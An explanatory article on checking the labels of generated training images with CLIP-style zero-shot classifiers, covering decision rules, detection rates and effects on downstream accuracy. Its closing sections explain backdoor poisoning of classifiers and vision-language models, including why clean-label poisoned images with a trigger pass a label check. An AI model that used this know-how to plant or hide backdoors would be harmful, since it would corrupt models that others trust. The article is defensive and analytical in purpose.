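# Checking the labels of generated images with zero-shot vision-language classifiers, and how such checks fail

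## How does a zero-shot classifier check an image's label?

Text-to-image models can supply training data for image classifiers. A user who needs pictures of dogs prompts a generator for "a photo of a dog", saves the images under the label "dog", and does the same for every other class. The result is a synthetic dataset, a training set whose images come from a generative model and whose labels come from the prompts. A classifier trained on this dataset is called the downstream classifier. The data is cheap because nobody has to photograph or annotate anything. But each label records only what the user asked for, and because nobody has looked at the images, the generator may have produced something else without anyone noticing.

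Generated datasets are usually too large to check by hand. The experiments in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) used 2,000 images per class from each of two image generators, Stable Diffusion and FLUX. At 2,000 images per class, a dataset covering the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, would contain two million images.

Image generators sometimes leave out things the prompt names. *Diverse and Tailored Image Generation for Zero-shot Multi-label Classification* (Zhang, Yuan and Huang, 2024) shows Stable Diffusion images that are missing one of the two objects in their prompts: a cup without the keyboard, a couch without the scissors, a cake without the dog. Richer prompts can make this worse. In *Is Synthetic Data from Generative Models Ready for Image Recognition?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2022) had a language model write whole sentences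 around each class name. Some of the resulting images focused on other things in the sentence, and in extreme cases the class was absent. Many generated images also match their label only partly. The grading instructions in *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images with varying amounts of snow or cartoon style, give human graders three options: "class", "partly class" and "not class".

The common remedy is a label check, which takes little compute and is already part of published data pipelines. The user runs a zero-shot classifier over the dataset and rejects the images that do not match their labels. A zero-shot classifier is a model that assigns images to classes described in words, without training on examples labelled for that task. The pass rate is the share of a given set of images that the check accepts. The classifier is usually CLIP or a related open model, so the check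 depends on what CLIP did and did not learn.

### How CLIP learns to match pictures with text

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover a broad range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query.

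CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns an image into a vector, and a text encoder turns a text into a vector with the same number of dimensions. CLIP rescales both vectors to length one, so that only their direction matters, and then compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This cosine similarity is the CLIP score.

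Each training batch contains N matching image-text pairs. Of the N² possible combinations of image and text, N are real pairs and N² − N are mismatches. For each image, the training procedure converts its similarities to all N texts into probabilities and penalises the model for probability assigned to the wrong texts. It does the same for each text across the N images, then averages the two penalties. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one correct text and 32,767 wrong ones.

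A label check with CLIP is comparative, because CLIP learned which text fits a picture better than the other texts in the batch. Its training did not set an absolute score, such as 0.3, above which a text counts as a true description. It also did not require the text to describe everything in the picture.

OpenAI published CLIP's weights but kept the training data private. OpenCLIP is an open-source implementation of the same method, with a family of published models trained on public data. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained such models at several sizes on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web whose largest English subset, LAION-2B, holds 2.32 billion pairs. With the same architecture, the OpenCLIP model classified 75.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly against 75.5% for OpenAI's, and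 a larger OpenCLIP model reached 78.0%. OpenCLIP is useful to dataset auditors mainly because they can inspect its training data. However, an OpenCLIP model is not an independent check on OpenAI's. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that LAION-2B had already been filtered using OpenAI's CLIP, which removed pairs that CLIP scored as poor matches.

### From a picture to a verdict

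The user first puts the name of each class into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." Radford and colleagues give two reasons for not using the bare name. Captions on the web are rarely a single word, so a bare name looks unlike the text CLIP was trained on. Bare names can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a dog, but the word alone doesn't distinguish the dog from an athlete. The template alone raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and combining the vectors from 80 different templates per class added another 3.5. Cherti and colleagues also combined templates this way, averaging the vectors of all prompts for a class and rescaling the average to length one. For specialised datasets, it helps to add a hint to the template, such as "a type of pet".

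The text encoder has to process these prompts only once. Each image then requires one pass through the image encoder and one cosine similarity per class, so the check takes little enough compute to run on millions of pictures.

The cosines then become probabilities. If s_k is the cosine between the image and class k, and T is a number called the temperature, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(s_k/T) / sum_j exp(s_j/T)

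where the sum in the denominator runs over all classes. This is the softmax function. It makes every value positive and makes them add up to one. The temperature sets how strongly small differences in cosine count: the smaller T is, the more of the probability goes to the leader. CLIP learns T during training along with everything else. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and did not let 1/T rise above 100, because training became unstable otherwise.

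In an invented example, a picture has the label "dog", there are three classes, and 1/T is 100. The cosines are 0.30 for dog, 0.27 for cat and 0.20 for truck, which become 30, 27 and 20 when multiplied by 100. Divided by exp(30), their exponentials are 1, about 0.05 and about 0.00005, so dog gets 1/1.05, or about 95%. Cat gets just under 5% and truck practically nothing.

If the cosine for cat rises from 0.27 to 0.31 and the others stay the same, cat leads dog by 0.01. The scaling turns this into a lead of 1 in the exponent, so cat wins with about 73% against 27% for dog. A change of 0.04 in one cosine has switched the top label from dog to cat. Against a single rival, a lead of 0.022 is enough for 90%. A probability of 95% from CLIP therefore reflects a small gap between two cosines, multiplied by a hundred, and should not be read as a 95% chance that the label is right. At the starting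 temperature of 0.07, the same cosines for the first picture would have put dog in front with only 53%.

The formula also uses only the differences between cosines, which is awkward for a label check. If all three values in the first example were 0.12 lower, at 0.18, 0.15 and 0.08, dog would still have 95%. An image of an empty lawn could produce these values if it resembled none of the classes but was slightly closer to "a photo of a dog" than to the other two descriptions.

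### Four decision rules

Published checks use four rules to decide whether to accept an image's label: the label must be the top class, its probability must exceed a threshold, the image must be in the top share of its class by CLIP score, or a different kind of model must give the right answer to a yes-or-no question about the image. The table applies the CLIP-based rules to four invented images, all labeled "dog", again with 1/T at 100.

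| Picture | Cosines for dog, cat, truck | Probability of dog | Label must be top class | Probability must exceed 0.8 | Rank by CLIP score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear dog | 0.30, 0.27, 0.20 | 95% | accept | accept | joint first |
| A dog that looks like a cat | 0.30, 0.31, 0.20 | 27% | reject | reject | joint first |
| A dog beside a cat | 0.29, 0.29, 0.20 | 50% | tie | reject | third |
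| An empty lawn | 0.18, 0.15, 0.08 | 95% | accept | accept | last |

The top-class rule needs only the complete list of classes. It has no number to tune, and the temperature does not matter because it never changes which class comes first. The rule rejects a correctly labelled image whenever the classifier misclassifies that image. The best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues ranked the right class first for 76.2% of ImageNet photographs and in the top five for 95%. If generated images behave like those photographs, the rule rejects about a quarter of the correctly labelled ones, while a softer version that accepts a label anywhere in the top five rejects about one in twenty. The softer version will also accept many wrong labels that are similar to the right one.

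A zero-shot check rejects more correct labels when the classes are closely related. In *Attributed Synthetic Data Generation for Zero-shot Domain-specific Image Classification*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 training images of 200 bird species and measured how well several CLIP models recognise real pictures of those species. The best model on photographs, a high-resolution ViT-L/14, classified 63.3% of the photographs and 43.9% of the paintings correctly. A check that accepts a label only if it is the model's top class would therefore reject more than half of the correct labels on paintings like these. Such a check can also accept a wrong label, because some class always ranks first, even when the picture shows none of them, as with an empty lawn.

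He and colleagues used a probability threshold in a step they call CLIP Filter, which removes generated images with low CLIP zero-shot confidence. This rule needs the class list, the temperature and a choice of cut-off. A cut-off above one half is stricter than the top-class rule, because any label that passes must also be the top class. A low cut-off can be more lenient. At 0.2, the dog that looks like a cat would pass with its 27% probability for "dog", although "cat" is the top class.

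The probabilities also depend on the class list. If someone adds "puppy" to the three classes and it scores the same 0.30 as "dog" on the first picture, the probability of dog drops from 95% to just under 49%. A cut-off tuned on one list is therefore not safe to reuse on another. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) uses only two classes, bubble and no bubble, to check generated pictures for laboratory automation. The score is a classifier's output f for images meant to show a bubble and 1 − f for the rest. The pipeline keeps an image only if this score and a separate quality score both clear their thresholds. It also includes a spot audit of a small fraction of the images to guard against drift, which seems sensible wherever a fixed cut-off is applied to many batches.

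Ranking images by score requires neither rival labels nor a fixed score cut-off. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to score each image against the text for its own label, took the highest score when a class had several text templates, and kept the top 30% of each class. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) combines the score for "Photo of a {class}" with the image's similarity to the centre of its group in CLIP's vector space, and keeps the highest-ranked images.

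Ranking images within a class, rather than across the dataset, avoids comparing CLIP scores from different prompts. *Not Just Pretty Pictures* (2022) explains that these scores can differ in scale and location, so a score that is high for one prompt may be ordinary for another. The researchers scored each image once for its class and once for its style, then averaged the percentile ranks because the raw scores were not comparable.

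Ranking instead requires the user to guess how many images are bad, and it discards the chosen number even if the guess is wrong. Suppose a class has 1,000 images and the user keeps 300. If only 50 labels are wrong, the rule discards at least 650 good images. If 800 are wrong, it keeps at least 100 bad ones. Discarding good images may be tolerable when it is easy to generate more, but in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, dropping the worst 10%, 25% or 50% of images did not consistently improve the trained classifier. Ranking also doesn't compare scores across rival classes. It correctly puts the empty lawn last, but it cannot separate the clear dog from the picture that matches "cat" better, because both score 0.30 for "dog".

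The remaining rule replaces the CLIP score with visual question answering (VQA), in which a vision-language model answers a question about an image, here whether it contains the labelled object. VQA needs a well-chosen question, but no temperature or list of rival classes. It can also test more than the class. In *Does Feasibility Matter?* (2025), the model LLaVA-Next answers predefined questions about each generated image, and the pipeline drops images whose background, colour or texture doesn't match the prompt. *Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation* (2025) is stricter and keeps an image only if a larger LLaVA model confirms every listed feature at a confidence threshold of 0.85.

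Asking a model about each image is slow. That larger model needed about one minute per image on a single graphics processor, or 33 hours for 2,000 images and nearly four years for two million. A single question to a smaller or newer model will take much less time, but generating an answer in words still takes longer than computing a handful of cosines. This method also makes different errors from comparing cosines. The correct answer to "Is there a dog in this picture?" is yes even when a cat fills the frame and a dog sits far in the background, so a truthful answer can let a poor training image through. A question about the main subject would handle that case better. The model must also be able to recognize the class, so asking whether a bird is a black-footed albatross helps only if the model can tell that species from its relatives.

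### When several labels are correct

The picture of a dog beside a cat gets 50% in the table, although both the picture and its label are correct. This happens because softmax divides a total probability of one among all the classes, which suits images that show exactly one of them. When two labels are both true, each lowers the other's probability, and three equally good labels can get at most a third each. A threshold that works for images of single objects can therefore reject an image that correctly shows several objects from the prompt.

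Zhang and colleagues needed images with two objects each, so they could not avoid this. Their remedy, which they call grouping softmax, removes the competition between labels that are supposed to be true together. They split the classes into those that the prompt names (the positives) and all others (the negatives). Each positive then gets a softmax of its own, in which it competes with the negatives only. In the notation used above, the probability of a positive class i is

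p_i = exp(s_i/T) / (exp(s_i/T) + sum_n exp(s_n/T))

with the sum running over the negatives. Every negative class ends up with one value per group, and the method averages these.

For the image of a dog beside a cat, each of the two labels now competes only with truck. Each has a cosine 0.09 higher than truck's, so each gets more than 99.9%. The method still detects a missing object. If the prompt specifies a cake and a dog but the generator draws only the cake, the cosines might be 0.30 for cake, 0.19 for dog and 0.20 for truck. Cake then passes easily, but dog scores below truck and gets 27%.

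Zhang and colleagues combined two of the rules described earlier to decide which images to accept. Every positive had to exceed a threshold, and the positives had to rank above all other classes. For a prompt with two objects, those had to be the top two. On the classes of MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, they set the threshold at 0.5. On NUS-WIDE, whose training images carry seven labels on average, they lowered it to 0.1 and required only that the positives be among the top seven. They explain that the categories in NUS-WIDE overlap. For example, "cat" falls under "animal", and "mountain" usually comes with "rocks". Grouping does not help there, because it protects only the labels that the prompt names. If the prompt names a cat and not an animal, "animal" stays among the negatives and takes probability away from "cat", even though it is a correct label. On NUS-WIDE they also used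 the classifier to add labels, giving the image any other class that was in the top seven and above the threshold.

### Terms for deliberate errors

The wrong labels discussed so far were accidental. People can also deliberately plant images in a dataset, and security researchers have their own terms for these.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training. A backdoored classifier works normally on ordinary images but predicts a chosen class, the target class, when an image contains a pattern called the trigger. If the target class is "dog", the downstream classifier tells cats from dogs as well as any other, except that it labels a picture of a cat "dog" when the picture contains the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary test images therefore doesn't reveal the backdoor. To measure it, one adds the trigger to test images and calculates the attack success rate (ASR), the share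 of these images that the trained classifier assigns to the target class. If the classifier labels 930 of 1,000 cat pictures with the trigger as "dog", the ASR is 93%.

The attacker plants the backdoor through poisoned training images, whose labels may be true or false. In wrong-label poisoning, which the literature calls dirty-label, the poisoned images belong to other classes but carry the target class's label. For example, a picture of a cat with the trigger may be stored under "dog". A label check handles this like any other labelling error. The image resembles "a photo of a cat" more than "a photo of a dog", so the top-class rule rejects it, provided that the checking model is sound and the trigger does not disturb its scores.

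In correct-label poisoning, which the literature calls clean-label poisoning, the poisoned images show the class on their label and also contain the trigger. For example, a picture of a dog with the trigger is stored under "dog". The check compares the picture with the words "a photo of a dog", and they match.

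## How well does the check find ordinary labelling errors?

A zero-shot classifier finds some labelling errors easily and misses others, depending mainly on how much the picture resembles the class it is wrongly labelled as. Image generators produce both easy cases, such as a truck labelled "dog", and hard ones, such as one type of aircraft labelled as another.

### Why generated images miss their labels

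Some errors begin with an ambiguous class name. A generator given the prompt "a photo of a crane" may draw the machine or the bird, and either picture is labelled with the class the user intended. In *Let Training Guide Selection*, Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026) clarified ambiguous names in the prompts before generating images for the 100 everyday classes of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. A label check can find an error caused by an ambiguous name only if the check's own text includes a hint that the prompt lacked, such as "a type of bird".

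Other errors come from more detailed prompts, which users have language models write because varied pictures make better training data. Geng and colleagues asked a language model for captions that place the class in front of a background or in a spatial relation such as "next to" or "below", which usually requires a second object. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, He and colleagues found that a classifier trained on pictures generated from whole sentences was 0.68 percentage points less accurate than one trained on pictures generated from plain class names. They suspect that some sentences contained the names of other classes. Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the language model to describe a single subject filling most of the frame and to avoid wide shots and groups.

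Confusion between similar classes produces subtler errors. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing and two sets of wheels at the rear, but many of the A320s generated in the study by Geng and colleagues had the wrong engines or wheels. These images are recognisable as aircraft but may not show any other type in the dataset, so it isn't clear that a better label exists. A CLIP check is of little use here, because CLIP often gets the aircraft type wrong even in real photographs. The ViT-B/16 version that He and colleagues tested classified 24.8% of such photographs correctly.

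In an unusual style, such as a cartoon or sketch, the generator may leave out the features that identify the object. The check is also less reliable, because CLIP recognises correct sketches less often than photographs. In tests by He and colleagues, the same model classified 68.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 46.2% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, which covers the same classes.

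### Random errors are easier to find than real ones

The most favourable measurements come from experiments in which researchers corrupt correct labels on purpose. Wei, Li and colleagues did this in *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (2024), using four sets of photographs: CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, a set of car models and a set of bird species. They replaced 20% to 60% of the labels, then accepted an image only if its label was CLIP's top class. Between 99.3% and 99.97% of the accepted labels were correct, but the check also rejected 36% to 47% of the correctly labelled images.

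These figures also imply that the check caught 99.6% of the errors. With 20% of its 50,000 training labels wrong, CIFAR-100 has 40,000 correct labels and 10,000 wrong ones. The check accepted 63.6% of the correct labels, or about 25,450. Since 99.83% of the labels it accepted were correct, it accepted only about 43 wrong ones.

Chance explains nearly all of this result. The researchers drew the wrong labels at random, and CLIP misclassified about 36% of the correctly labelled images. A wrong label passes only if CLIP mistakenly picks that label out of the 99 wrong ones, so about 0.36/99 of the wrong labels should pass, or 37 in 10,000. That is close to the 43 that passed. A random wrong label usually has nothing to do with the picture, so the experiment contains few of the errors that are hard to find. Wei and colleagues also tried corruptions that depended on the image and got much the same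 result.

Wei and colleagues' main method keeps more of the correctly labelled images. It learns two texts for each class, a positive one that describes the class and a negative one that acts as a threshold, and accepts an image if it is closer to the positive text. In every test, the method accepted at least 95% of the correctly labelled images, and between 94% and 99.5% of the labels it accepted were correct. However, it has to train on the dataset it checks, so it is not zero-shot. For three datasets with naturally occurring errors, they also required the label to match the model's prediction, because real errors follow more complex patterns.

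Tests on real errors give much lower detection rates. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which people have relabelled in two separate projects. In one project, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, and by this standard 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. By the other project's standard, 15.7% are wrong. The two projects agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so the standard used to measure detection rates is itself uncertain.

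Guo's subject is hard benchmarks, which researchers often build by keeping the images that classifiers get wrong. A top-class label check would reject exactly these images, so the same counts describe such a check. Guo links them with a formula:

θ = πc/f

Here π is the fraction of labels in the whole set that are wrong, f is the fraction of images the classifier rejects, θ is the fraction of rejected images whose labels are wrong, and c is the fraction of all wrong labels the classifier catches. Guo reports θ and f for several rules, and solving for c gives the last column of the table.

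| An image is out if its label disagrees with | Images rejected | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| one ResNet-50 | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| all of four models | 10.8% | 41.4% | about 40% |
| all of 66 supervised classifiers | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 in every one of 324 crops | 3.3% | 53.6% | about 16% |

A ResNet-50 is a common image classifier, here trained on ImageNet's own labels. Used as a label check, it would miss more than a third of the wrong labels, and 72% of the images it rejected would be correctly labelled. Requiring several models to disagree with a label makes each rejection more reliable but misses more errors. The CLIP rule is unusually lenient because an image passes if CLIP gives the right answer for any one of 324 zoomed crops, so its 16% is weak evidence about a check that classifies each image once.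 For single classifiers, the median share caught was 53%, well below 99.6%.

Real errors are harder to find, probably because the wrong label is often related to the image. Guo ran a ResNet-50 on zoomed crops of the wrongly labelled images it had at first rejected. For 78% of these images, the classifier accepted the wrong label on at least one crop, presumably because the crop framed a similar object.

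The check also rejects some kinds of correctly labelled images more than others. Of the photographs that all 66 classifiers rejected, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and 13% had a correct label and a single labelled object. At this strict setting, then, competition between several true labels causes more false alarms on ordinary ImageNet photographs than difficult views of one object do.

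The class list also affects how many errors the check finds. Guo ran a ResNet-50 on the 10,000 photographs from 200 of the ImageNet classes, where 6.5% of the labels are wrong, and rejected an image only if the classifier failed on ten crops with low confidence. When the classifier could choose only among those 200 classes, the check rejected 2.3% of the images, of which 24.1% had wrong labels. With all 1,000 classes available, it rejected 6.9%, of which 28% had wrong labels. By the same formula, the short list caught about 9% of the errors and the long one about 30%. With a short list, the wrong label is more likely to be the nearest match for a picture of something else. Someone who generates a dataset with ten classes could therefore add other plausible classes to the check, even though no image has those labels.

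Newer vision-language models still miss wrong labels and flag correct ones. Guo used two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check ImageNet labels, and counted a label as wrong only when both models flagged it. On 292 randomly chosen photographs, 68% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the check found 47% of the wrong labels. On images that other classifiers had already rejected, these figures rose to 86% and 68%. On ImageNet-A, a benchmark of photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, the check found only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had identified. The annotator also missed 4 of 14 known errors in a control test.

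A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right in domains where the classifier is weak. *ViLU* (2025) compares methods that estimate whether CLIP's answer is right. It measures them by AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs on which CLIP was right only 35.8% of the time, two existing methods reached AUCs of 64.1% and 74.3%. Raising the probability threshold of a label check would therefore separate good labels from bad ones poorly on such images.

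The rest of the dataset can supply information that a single image lacks. *LEMoN* (2024) starts from the CLIP distance between an image and its text, then adds two comparisons, one with the image's nearest neighbours and one with the text's. If the ten images most similar to a picture are all labelled "cat", a "dog" label on that picture is suspicious. The method gives less weight to neighbours that are far away or probably mislabelled themselves. It should work best on isolated errors. If a generator draws the same wrong object for most of a class, the neighbours will share the error and make the wrong label look correct.

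All of these tests used photographs, and none measured how many errors a check finds in a synthetic dataset. Geng and colleagues give a small example from generated images. Three of their pictures labelled "flute" were obviously wrong to the human eye, yet had CLIP scores of 0.285, 0.265 and 0.263. Among real images they had collected for the same label, a score of 0.249 was enough to be in the top 30%. Any cut-off on the CLIP score high enough to remove these three pictures would also have removed many of the better real ones.

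### When errors are rare

Even an accurate check can reject more correctly labelled images than mislabelled ones when few labels are wrong. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 images in a synthetic dataset (3%) are mislabelled, and the check catches 90% of them but also rejects 5% of the correctly labelled images. It removes 270 mislabelled images and 485 correctly labelled ones, and leaves 30 errors among the remaining 9,245.

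The check cut the share of wrong labels from 3% to about 0.3%. But only 36% of the rejected images were mislabelled, so the number of rejections is a poor estimate of the number of errors. A user who counted all 755 rejections as errors would conclude that 7.5% of the dataset was mislabelled, which is two and a half times the true share.

The rates in this example are invented and somewhat favourable to the check. Applying two sets of rates from the photograph tests to the same 10,000 images gives quite different results.

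| Rates | Bad images removed | Good images removed | Errors left | Share of errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: 90% caught, 5% of good images rejected | 270 | 485 | 30 of 9,245 | 0.3% |
| CLIP on random errors in CIFAR-100: 99.6% caught, 36.4% rejected | 299 | 3,531 | 1 of 6,170 | 0.02% |
| ResNet-50 on real errors in ImageNet: 63% caught, 20% rejected | 189 | 1,940 | 111 of 7,871 | 1.4% |

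With the ImageNet rates, the user loses a fifth of the good images and only halves the error rate. Which row best matches a synthetic dataset depends on the kind of errors it contains. Results for pictures of a completely different class should be closer to the second row, and results for the misdrawn aircraft should be closer to the third row or worse.

A human can estimate these rates by inspecting samples of the rejected and accepted images. In the first row, 100 rejected images would contain about 64 good ones, which is enough to show that the check is too strict. Errors among the accepted images are much harder to find, because at a rate of 0.3%, someone would have to look at about 300 images to see one on average.

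A low average error rate can also hide a class with many errors. If the 10,000 images are spread evenly over 100 classes and all 30 remaining errors are in "flute", about 30% of the flute images are wrong, although the error rate for the whole dataset is only about 0.3%. Such concentrated errors are plausible in generated data, because a generator that draws a flute wrongly once will probably do so again. Inspecting a few accepted images from every class is therefore more informative than inspecting the same total number from the whole pool.

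### Does filtering improve the trained classifier?

Removing wrong labels should help the downstream classifier, but removing many good images may hurt it. Published experiments show small gains or no consistent gain.

Ruifei He and colleagues introduced the CLIP Filter in 2022, when image generators were much weaker than they are now. They generated 2,000 pictures per class with GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, applied the filter, and trained only the final layer of a classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder. Across 17 datasets, their complete method raised average accuracy from 55.1% to 59.5% with a small CLIP model, and by 2.9 points with a larger one. Little of this gain came from the filter. In separate tests of each step, adding the filter to the varied prompts raised accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 points on EuroSAT when the classifier learned from a single hard label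 per image, and by 0.8 and 0.4 points when it learned from CLIP's scores for all classes.

*Not Just Pretty Pictures*, which found no consistent gain from filtering, had a different purpose. The researchers trained ordinary classifiers on real images from one domain, such as photographs, added generated images in other styles, and tested on real images from those other domains. The generated images helped a good deal, and with a ResNet-50 and simple prompts they beat the strongest conventional method of varying training images by 5%. The researchers found that the way of steering the generator mattered most, followed by the choice of prompts. Filtering may have helped so little because the experiment needed images in unusual styles, on which CLIP scores are least reliable.

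Geng and colleagues say that filtering by CLIP score improves performance, but in their main comparison, filtered generated images were still much less useful for training than filtered real ones. They fine-tuned CLIP either on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or on real images from LAION-2B, the generator's own training data, and filtered both sets in the same way. On the aircraft benchmark, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of real images raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match the accuracy reached with 15,000 real ones.

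The CLIP scores did not reflect this gap, since the filtered generated images scored as high as the real ones or higher on average. Geng and colleagues looked for the cause by running the real images through Stable Diffusion with varying amounts of noise, which adds the generator's blurs and distortions but keeps the content. On the aircraft benchmark, training on these altered images reduced accuracy at every noise level. But even heavily distorted versions of real images trained better classifiers than images generated from text. So the gap comes partly from artefacts and partly from wrong or missing details in the content, and a CLIP score for "a photo of an Airbus A320" measures neither very well.

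*Does Feasibility Matter?*, the 2025 study that filters with LLaVA-NeXT, tests whether a picture has to be realistic to be useful. It edited real photographs of pets, cars and aircraft so that the background, colour or texture was either plausible or impossible for that class, for example by placing a Yorkshire terrier on a lake shore or on an oil rig. It then fine-tuned CLIP on the filtered images. Plausible and impossible images mostly gave accuracies within 0.3 points of each other. The largest difference for backgrounds was on aircraft, at 86.8% against 85.0%, and impossible colours and textures made learning harder more often than impossible backgrounds did. Both sets went through the filter, so the experiment does not measure what the filter contributes. The results suggest that a strange scene alone is a poor reason to reject an image.

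Wu and colleagues avoid judging images by appearance at all. They score a generated image by whether learning from it would also reduce the classifier's error on real images. Training changes a model's parameters by small steps along the gradient of its loss, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. If the model takes a step of size η on a generated image s, the loss on real images falls by approximately

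Δ ≈ η · (∇L_real · ∇ℓ_s)

where ∇L_real is the gradient for real images, ∇ℓ_s is the gradient for the generated image, and the product in brackets is large when the two point the same way. A negative value means that the step makes the model worse on real images. A wrong label would often have this effect, but so might bad details under a correct label.

The method, called FROST, estimates the real gradient from recent batches of real training images and scores each generated image against it during training. If a batch's average score is in a normal range, FROST keeps the whole batch. Otherwise it drops the lowest-scoring quarter of the images and any with extremely high scores. It drops the latter because images that are expected to help a lot at the next step may not produce lasting progress. In one test, training on the highest-scoring batches gave an early lead, but after 30 steps accuracy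 was 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for batches with moderate scores.

Wu and colleagues tested FROST on CIFAR-100, using all the real training images and up to 2,000 generated images per class. Without generated images, the classifier reached 76.0% accuracy. Adding all the generated images raised accuracy to between 79.3% and 80.3%, depending on which of three generators made them. Using FROST to remove about a quarter of the generated images added another 0.58 to 1.14 points. Removing the same number at random changed accuracy by between −0.12 and +0.29 points, so a gain of a few tenths of a point may have nothing to do with which images a filter removed.

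Wu and colleagues' image baselines for FROST were random selection, two methods that select by training loss, and two that compare CLIP image features of generated and real pictures without using the label text. The last two scored between 0.39 points below and 0.45 points above keeping everything. The experiment shows that FROST improved on these methods, but it does not show that FROST beats a label check, because CLIP-score selection was not among the baselines. FROST also needs real images with labels that the user trusts, and many people generate data because they have no such images.

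### Unusual images that are correct

A label check rejects the images it scores as the poorest matches for their class, and some of these are correct images that would be useful for training the classifier. In the example with 10,000 images, suppose that 600 of the good ones show their object from behind or partly hidden. If all 485 wrongly rejected images come from this group, only 115 of these unusual views remain. Their share of the dataset falls from 6% to just over 1%, even though the check wrongly rejected only 5% of the good images.

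Such images exist in real datasets. Guo collected 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 supervised classifiers got wrong, and found 444 for which both relabelling projects agreed that the picture showed its labelled class and no other. If used to check labels, most of the 66 classifiers would reject each of these 444 images. Other models, not used in the selection, classified 44% of them correctly, so they are difficult but not impossible to classify.

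Variety can help the downstream classifier more than clean labels do. On EuroSAT, He and colleagues gained 6.7 points by replacing plain class names with varied sentences, and a further 0.4 by filtering the resulting images. The varied sentences also introduced wrong pictures, so the aim is to remove those without losing the variety. Ranking by CLIP score and keeping only the top of each class seems the riskiest way to do this, because it selects typical pictures even when every label is correct. A user could instead set a lenient threshold and inspect the images just below it. If many of them are correctly labelled and share some feature, such as a night scene or a rear view, the check is reducing variety.

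### Errors that the generator and the checker may share

The generator and the checker can also make the same mistake. Geng and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion uses OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 to turn prompts into vectors. A user who checks the images with the same CLIP model relies on its text encoder twice. If that encoder represents "flute" badly, the generator may draw the wrong instrument, and the image may still match the checker's text vector well because that vector comes from the same encoder.

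This is an inference, and none of the studies above measures how often it happens. The high scores of the three bad flutes are consistent with it, but they could have other causes. For example, generated images often show one large object in the middle of the frame, which may raise their scores whichever encoder is used. A proper test would have people grade images from one generator, then compare the errors missed by two equally accurate checkers, one that shares the generator's text encoder and one that uses a different encoder.

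Switching from OpenAI's CLIP to an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B may leave some of the errors in place. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was also trained on LAION-2B, and OpenAI's CLIP was used to help select the data in it. If web captions often use a class name for the wrong thing, Stable Diffusion and the OpenCLIP model may have learned the same mistake.

Guo's counts show that the results of different classifiers can overlap strongly. A typical single classifier rejected 53% of the wrongly labelled ImageNet photographs. If the results of the 66 classifiers had been independent, almost none of these photographs would have been rejected by all of them, but about 21% were. Part of the overlap must come from labels that are plainly wrong, and all 66 classifiers were trained on ImageNet labels, so the figure can't be applied to a generator and its checker. But the overlap does mean that a second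 checker that catches half of all errors on its own can't be assumed to catch half of the errors the first one missed.

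## Why does a correctly labelled image with a trigger pass?

A label check tests whether the label is correct, not whether the image contains a trigger. The table shows the four possible combinations for images labelled "dog", with "dog" as the target class.

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | A dog: an ordinary training image, which should pass | A dog with the trigger: correct-label poisoning, which should also pass |
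| Label wrong | A cat: an ordinary labelling error, which should fail | A cat with the trigger: wrong-label poisoning, which should also fail |

A label check is meant to remove wrongly labelled images, so it catches a poisoned image only if the label is also wrong. Attackers know this. *CBV*, a 2026 paper on backdoors in vision-language models, says that earlier poisoned samples were easy to detect because their images and texts did not match. Its own attack avoids the mismatch and still reaches an attack success rate above 80%.

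### The check judges one image at a time

A backdoor comes from a correlation between the trigger and a label across the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 1,000 correctly labelled images each, and the trigger appears in 200 of the dog images and nowhere else. Dogs make up 10% of the dataset but 100% of the images with the trigger, so a classifier can reduce its training error by treating the trigger as evidence for "dog".

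Now suppose that someone adds the same trigger to 200 images in each of the other nine classes. Of the 2,000 images with the trigger, 200 (10%) are labelled "dog", the same share as in the whole dataset. The trigger no longer helps predict the label, so connecting it with dogs would not make the classifier more accurate.

The 1,000 dog pictures are identical in the two datasets. A label check that takes one image and one label at a time must therefore return the same results for them in both, although only one dataset contains a backdoor. Ranking the images within their class doesn't help, because the whole class is the same in both datasets.

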